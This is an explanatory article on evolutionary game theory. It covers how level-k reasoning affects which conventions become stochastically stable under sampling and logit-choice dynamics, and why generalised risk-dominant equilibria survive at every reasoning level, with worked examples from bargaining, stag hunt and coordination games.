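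Level-2 row players predict their opponents' choices by sampling their own population's past choices. A column player prefers right once more than 7/17 of row players choose down, so a level-2 row player who finds 42 such choices in her sample of 100 expects her opponent to choose right, and plays down. An actual column player, who draws a larger sample, would need to see 83. If some row players are level 2, it therefore takes only 42 mistakes to upset the convention of up and left. Down and right becomes the stable convention, and row players earn 9 instead of 10.

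In both games, the level-2 players act too early on the belief that their rivals are about to change. In the bargaining game, they expect the rivals to concede a coin, and acting on this wins them the coin. Here they expect the rivals to switch to the convention the rivals prefer, and acting on this helps to establish that convention.

The effects are even larger when every member of one population is level 2. Both sides then look only at that population's past choices, so the other side's mistakes no longer matter. In the demand game, the fewer coins the other side has left, the higher the proportion of excessive demands in its sample must be before it gives up another. With 12 coins, the level-2 population gets 9, and Sáez-Martí and Weibull showed that its share approaches the whole amount as the coins get smaller.

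Matros found that a small rule change reverses this. In the "strict demand game", the players get nothing unless their demands add up to exactly the whole pie. If an A player mistakenly asks for a single coin, a B player can benefit only by demanding the other 11. The less B already gets, the fewer such mistakes it takes to make her switch. The convention where she already gets 11 is the hardest to upset, so the clever population ends up with 1 of the 12 coins, and with almost nothing when the coins are very small.

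### Other beliefs about the rival

Khan and Peeters found the same closed sets, and the same selection among them, when they let each player think that her rival could be at any lower level, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, instead of being sure that he was exactly one level below her. If a player expects every possible kind of rival to stay inside a closed set, her best reply lies inside it too, whatever probability she assigns to each kind. It therefore takes as many mistakes as before to change her mind.

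Khan and Peeters' other check does make a difference. Level-2 players may not know their rivals' payoffs, so it has them use their own instead, in games where both populations have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same way. People often assume that others are like themselves, so this is at least as plausible as assuming that they know others' payoffs exactly. Play still settles in the same closed sets, because in such games these depend only on the rankings, but the number of mistakes needed to leave each set can change.

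Suppose that both sides of the demand game have equal samples and very small coins, and that A players value their share x at x while B players value theirs at its square root. B players then give way more readily, because a small concession reduces their payoff by a smaller proportion. If all players know each other's payoffs, A players get two thirds of the pie. If level-2 B players instead assume that A players share their payoffs, they expect A players to give way as readily as they would. Fewer mistakes are then enough to make them demand more, and the stable outcome moves to an equal split.

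Khan and Peeters find that when the two sides draw samples of different sizes and both include level-2 players, the outcome can be an equal split, Young's original solution, or a reversed version in which each side's bargaining power depends on the size of the other side's sample.

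## Why risk-dominant equilibria survive at every level

In models where players sample past play, a few level-2 players can change which convention prevails. But Nax and Newton find that when everyone sees and responds to the current actions of all the others, an equilibrium that is risk-dominant in a suitably general sense is stochastically stable whatever the players' levels.

### Risk dominance in larger games

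In a symmetric coordination game with two actions, A is risk-dominant if it is the better reply to an opponent who tosses a coin:

u(A, A) + u(A, B) ≥ u(B, A) + u(B, B).

In the stag hunt, hare meets this condition. Harsanyi and Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988, and Peski (2010), in *Generalized risk-dominance and asymmetric dynamics*, extended it to games with many players and actions.

To state the extended version, take a candidate equilibrium and write A for each player's action in it, even if these actions differ between players. A profile lists one action for every player. Two profiles s and t are "A-associated" if every player plays A in at least one of them. The candidate is generalised risk-dominant if, for every such pair and every player i,

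uᵢ(A, s) + uᵢ(A, t) ≥ max uᵢ(other, s) + max uᵢ(other, t),

where uᵢ(A, s) is what i earns from A when the others play as in s, and each maximum is over i's other actions. If a player would gain by abandoning A in one profile, she would thus lose at least as much by abandoning it in the other.

Suppose six hunters stand in a ring, and each makes one choice, stag or hare, against both neighbours. Hare always gives a payoff of 6, and stag gives 4 for each neighbour who also hunts stag. In a pair of associated profiles, each neighbour hunts hare at least once, so hunting stag earns at most 8 over the two profiles, while hunting hare earns 12. Everyone hunting hare is therefore generalised risk-dominant. Peski shows that the same result holds on any network if the action is risk-dominant between each pair of neighbours.

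Nax and Newton show in a 2021 draft that equilibria in dominant strategies also qualify. One example is both suspects confessing in the prisoner's dilemma. Another is every bidder offering what the item is worth to them in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

### Level-1 players and two kinds of mistake

The classic result comes from *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), in which a finite population moves towards whichever action currently does better, but players sometimes make mistakes, called mutations. Suppose 100 hunters each hunt with all the others. It takes 25 mistakes to make hare the better choice when everyone hunts stag, but 75 to make stag the better choice when everyone hunts hare. When mistakes are rare, the population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare. Young found the same for players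 who respond to a sample of past play.

These calculations treat all mistakes as equally likely, however much they reduce the payoff. *Population Games* (Blume 1995) compares this assumption with the logit rule, which Blume had applied to the same problem in 1993. Under the logit rule with precision λ and noise η = 1/λ, a mistake that reduces the payoff by d is e^(−d/η) times as likely as the best reply. In large populations, both rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

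With only two players, the logit rule and a rule that makes all mistakes equally likely can select different equilibria. Suppose Alice and Bob earn 3 each if both play A, 2 each if both play B, and nothing otherwise. If all mistakes are equally likely, a single mistake can end either equilibrium, so both are stochastically stable. Under the logit rule, only the A equilibrium is stochastically stable, because a player loses 3 by abandoning A but only 2 by abandoning B.

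### Two level-2 players

In Nax and Newton's model, levels again start from current play. Each player is active in each period with a fixed probability, and inactive players repeat their last action. An active player forecasts the others' actions according to her level, ignoring their possible mistakes, and then chooses by the logit rule.

Suppose Alice and Bob are both level 2. Alice expects Bob to match whatever she is doing now. If she is playing A, she thinks that A will earn 3 and B nothing, so when active she switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(3/η)). If she is playing B, she switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(2/η)). Bob's actual behaviour does not enter into it. Each player's action is therefore an independent chain, and the time it spends on A and on B is in the ratio

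(1 + e^(3/η)) : (1 + e^(2/η)).

With η = 0.5, the odds that a player plays A are about 404 to 56, so each player plays A about 88% of the time. The chance that exactly one plays A is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 21%.

Two level-1 players behave quite differently from day to day. If they never move at the same moment, the time they spend in each profile is proportional to e^(payoff/η), which allows a direct comparison:

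| Levels | Noise η | Each player on A | Both on A | Both on B | Mismatched | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both level 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.4% | 2.87 |
| Both level 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 77.3% | 1.5% | 21.3% | 2.35 |
| Both level 1 | 0.25 | 98% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.001% | 2.98 |
| Both level 2 | 0.25 | 98% | 96.4% | 0.03% | 3.5% | 2.89 |

Each player's share of time on A is exactly the same at both levels. The level-1 players follow each other, so they nearly always match. The level-2 players never respond to each other, so without mistakes a mismatched pair would stay mismatched forever. With mistakes, each drifts to A separately, because a player is more likely to leave B by mistake than to leave A. At noise of 0.5, their failure to coordinate still lowers each player's payoff by 0.52 per period.

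Deeper reasoning also does not help players find the better equilibrium of the stag hunt. A level-2 hunter thinks she would lose 3 by switching from hare to stag but only 1 by switching from stag to hare. With η = 0.5, level-1 and level-2 hunters both hunt hare 98% of the time.

### Why the levels drop out

Nax and Newton's proof starts from a single active player and a pair of A-associated profiles, s and t. Suppose some action other than A is her best reply to s. By generalised risk dominance, she would lose at least as much by abandoning A in t as she gains by abandoning it in s, so A must be her best reply to t. Every player's best reply is therefore A in at least one of the two profiles, so the best replies to s and t are also A-associated. The same argument applies to the best replies to those, and so on, so a player's forecasts in the two situations are A-associated whatever her level.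 In the ring of hunters, for example, no one can expect both neighbours to hunt stag in s and also in t.

Applied to her forecasts, the definition implies that the player expects to lose at least as much by leaving A in s as by taking up A in t. Under the logit rule with small noise, she is therefore no more likely to leave A by mistake than to take it up by mistake. The argument holds even if her forecasts are completely wrong, as those of the two level-2 players often are, because it depends only on the bias in what she expects and in how she errs.

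Newton (2019), in *Conventions under Heterogeneous Choice Rules*, shows that the bias towards A survives three ways of combining players. The resistance of a move is the rate d at which its probability, roughly e^(−d/η), vanishes as the noise η falls. If Alice is sometimes level 1 and sometimes level 2, the level more likely to make the move dominates as noise vanishes, so the move's resistance is the smaller of the resistances at the two levels. The same is true if Alice and Bob follow different rules and move at different times. If they move at the same time, their probabilities multiply and their resistances add up. The rules can include copying the most successful player, caring about a friend's payoff, or moving jointly as a pair, as long as each rule is biased towards the same equilibrium.

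By Peski's theorem, the bias makes everyone playing A stochastically stable. For any series of moves that takes the population from everyone playing A to nobody playing A, the bias guarantees a matching series that starts where nobody plays A, is at least as easy at every step, and stays A-associated with the original throughout. Nobody plays A at the end of the original series, so everybody must play A at the end of the matching one. Getting to A is therefore at least as easy as getting away from it. If the inequality in the definition is strict, everyone playing A is the only stochastically stable profile under the logit rule.

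The argument doesn't require levels to be equal or constant. Players may draw new levels at random in every period, even if one person's level is correlated with another's. Levels may also rise until they reach some ceiling. For levels that rise without end, Nax and Newton assume that repeated best replies always lead to an equilibrium. Their argument doesn't cover such levels in the stag hunt, because a mismatched pair who keep best replying to each other swap actions forever.

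### Games with no such equilibrium

Many of the games that separate deep from shallow thinkers have no generalised risk-dominant equilibrium. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In a pure equilibrium of hawk-dove, one player must play hawk, but dove is the better reply to an opponent who chooses by coin toss. In the traveller's dilemma, a claim of $2 earns $2 against a claim of $2 and $4 against a claim of $100, or $6 in total. A claim of $99 earns $101 against the claim of $100 alone.

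Coordination games can also fail the test if the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. In Khan and Peeters' example, row and column earn 10 and 7 at up and left, 9 and 10 at down and right, and nothing otherwise. Against an opponent who tosses a coin, row prefers up and column prefers right, so neither equilibrium qualifies. Down and right is still risk-dominant in Harsanyi and Selten's sense, because they compare the products of what the two players lose by deviating alone, and 9 × 10 is greater than 10 × 7. So the two conditions differ here, although Nax and Newton describe theirs as equivalent to Harsanyi and Selten's in two-player games with two actions.

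Levels then matter a great deal, even under Nax and Newton's own dynamics. With very little noise, the players spend nearly all their time in the following profiles:

| Row player | Column player | Long-run profile | Earnings (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level 1 | Down, right | 9, 10 |
| Level 2 | Level 1 | Up, left | 10, 7 |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | Down, right | 9, 10 |
| Level 2 | Level 2 | Up, right | 0, 0 |

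A level-2 player settles on the action she likes best, and a level-1 partner follows. When both players are level 2, each settles on her own favourite, and because their actions mismatch they earn nothing. Less noise makes this worse, and the mismatch that vanished in the earlier example becomes permanent here.

This also explains most of the apparent conflict with the sampling models. Nax and Newton attribute the difference to sample sizes, since players who all respond to the current profile can't have samples of different sizes. But the games also differ, because no division of the 12 coins in the demand game is generalised risk-dominant. Suppose a player's share is x coins and the rival might demand either the rest or one coin more than the rest. Demanding x earns x in total over the two cases, while demanding x − 1 earns 2(x − 1), which is more whenever x is above 2. In any division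 of the 12 coins, at least one player gets more than 2.

When a two-action game has a strictly generalised risk-dominant equilibrium, that equilibrium also survives at every level in sampling models. Mistakes that fill less than half of the smaller sample are enough to upset the other equilibrium. To upset the risk-dominant one, mistakes must fill more than half of some player's sample, which takes the fewest mistakes when that sample is the smaller one. Level-2 players look at a different population's past, but the same comparison holds for them.

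### Forecasts and mistakes that break the result

Nax and Newton extend their theorem beyond level-k forecasts to any forecasting rule that turns A-associated profiles into A-associated forecasts. Two such rules are to expect everyone to do what the majority does now and to expect each person to copy a particular friend.

Expecting everyone to take the *least* popular action does not meet this condition. If most people play A in both s and t, the forecast is B both times. Under this rule, a population that mostly plays A expects B and starts switching to it, then switches back once most people play B. Forecasting the average action can fail too. If the actions are 0, 1 and 2, and half the players choose 0 while the other half choose 2, the average is 1. It is still 1 if the two halves swap actions, so nobody forecasts 0 in either case, although every player chooses 0 in one of the two cases.

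Real level-0 players, who choose at random, weaken the result in a different way, by making other profiles stochastically stable alongside the risk-dominant one. In their 2021 draft, Nax and Newton consider a star network in which a level-0 player at the centre interacts with everyone else, and the others interact only with her. If the others are all at the same odd level, they follow her random choices, and every profile is stochastically stable. If they are all at an even level, only her action varies. A level-2 player expects the centre to respond sensibly to the others and so ignores what she actually does. In this case, that keeps the others at the risk-dominant action.

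The theorem also requires that mistakes that lose more payoff be no more likely than mistakes that lose less. If all mistakes are equally likely, the risk-dominant profile is still stochastically stable, but other profiles may be too. In the example with payoffs of 3 and 2, two level-2 players whose mistakes are all equally likely spend half their time on each action and are mismatched half the time, however rare mistakes become.

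Mistake rates that depend on the current state can change which equilibrium is selected. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), Bergin and Lipman proved in 1996 that the right choice of mistake rates can select any state that is stable without mistakes. Suppose that hare hunters err with probability ε, but stag hunters err only with probability ε⁴. Among the 100 hunters, leaving stag takes 25 mistakes, which have a probability of the order of ε¹⁰⁰, and leaving hare takes 75, which have a probability of the order of ε⁷⁵. Stag therefore becomes the long-run outcome. Nax and Newton cite three experiments to support the view that people make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more. This is evidence for the logit rule and its relatives, but not for exact logit probabilities.

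### How long the long run is

With lower noise, players settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium more reliably but take longer to reach it. In the example with payoffs of 3 and 2, a level-2 player on B takes about 56 active periods on average to leave it when η is 0.5, about 3,000 when η is 0.25, and about 485 million when η is 0.1.

A large population in which everyone interacts with everyone else can take much longer to leave an equilibrium. If each of the 100 stag hunters chooses anew every period and errs 1% of the time, 25 or more will err together about once in 10²⁷ periods. *Coalitional stochastic stability* credits this objection about long waits to Ellison (1993), and adds that the wait is shorter when the population can move through a series of nearby states.

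The ring of six hunters shows how such steps work, and here the level does make a difference. Suppose all mistakes are equally likely, and count how many it takes to move the whole ring:

| Everyone's level | From all stag to all hare | From all hare to all stag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |

When everyone is level 1, one hunter who switches to hare by mistake makes her neighbours switch, they make theirs switch, and hare spreads around the ring. A level-2 hunter predicts what her neighbours will do by looking at *their* neighbours, who are herself and the people two places away. One mistake therefore spreads only to every other hunter, and it takes a second mistake to convert the rest. Hare eventually takes over at both levels, but because the level-2 ring needs two mistakes, it stays in the stag equilibrium for much longer when mistakes are rare.

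### Fully sophisticated players and the laboratory

Players at the far end of the scale reason all the way to an equilibrium in every period. Myatt and Wallace (2003), in *Sophisticated play by idiosyncratic agents*, study such players in a two-action coordination game where each person's payoffs differ slightly from everyone else's. The players start from what they have seen of past play and reason step by step to an equilibrium that allows for these differences.

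If players see the whole record of past play and the differences in their payoffs are tiny, they play one equilibrium almost all the time. The condition that selects this equilibrium is "closely related (but not identical) to risk-dominance". If players see a sufficiently small part of the record, they play the risk-dominant equilibrium whatever has happened before. Nax and Newton list this work as the case of infinite depth in their summary of risk-dominance results. That slightly oversimplifies it, because the exact match with risk dominance depends on players seeing only part of the record, and the noise comes from people's payoffs rather than their choices.

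Nax and Newton also cite several experiments in which people tended towards risk-dominant equilibria. In one, by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7. In the main version, a student earned 60 cents plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times her own effort. If everyone had chosen 7, each student would have earned $1.30, but most were choosing 1 by the tenth round.

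Generalised risk dominance doesn't explain this collapse. The lowest effort isn't generalised risk dominant, because a student who abandons an effort of 1 gains 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses only 10 cents if they all choose 1. The ordinary level-k model explains the collapse better. In a group of 16 where the others choose at random, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them picks 1. A level-1 student therefore picks 1, and so do students at every higher level.
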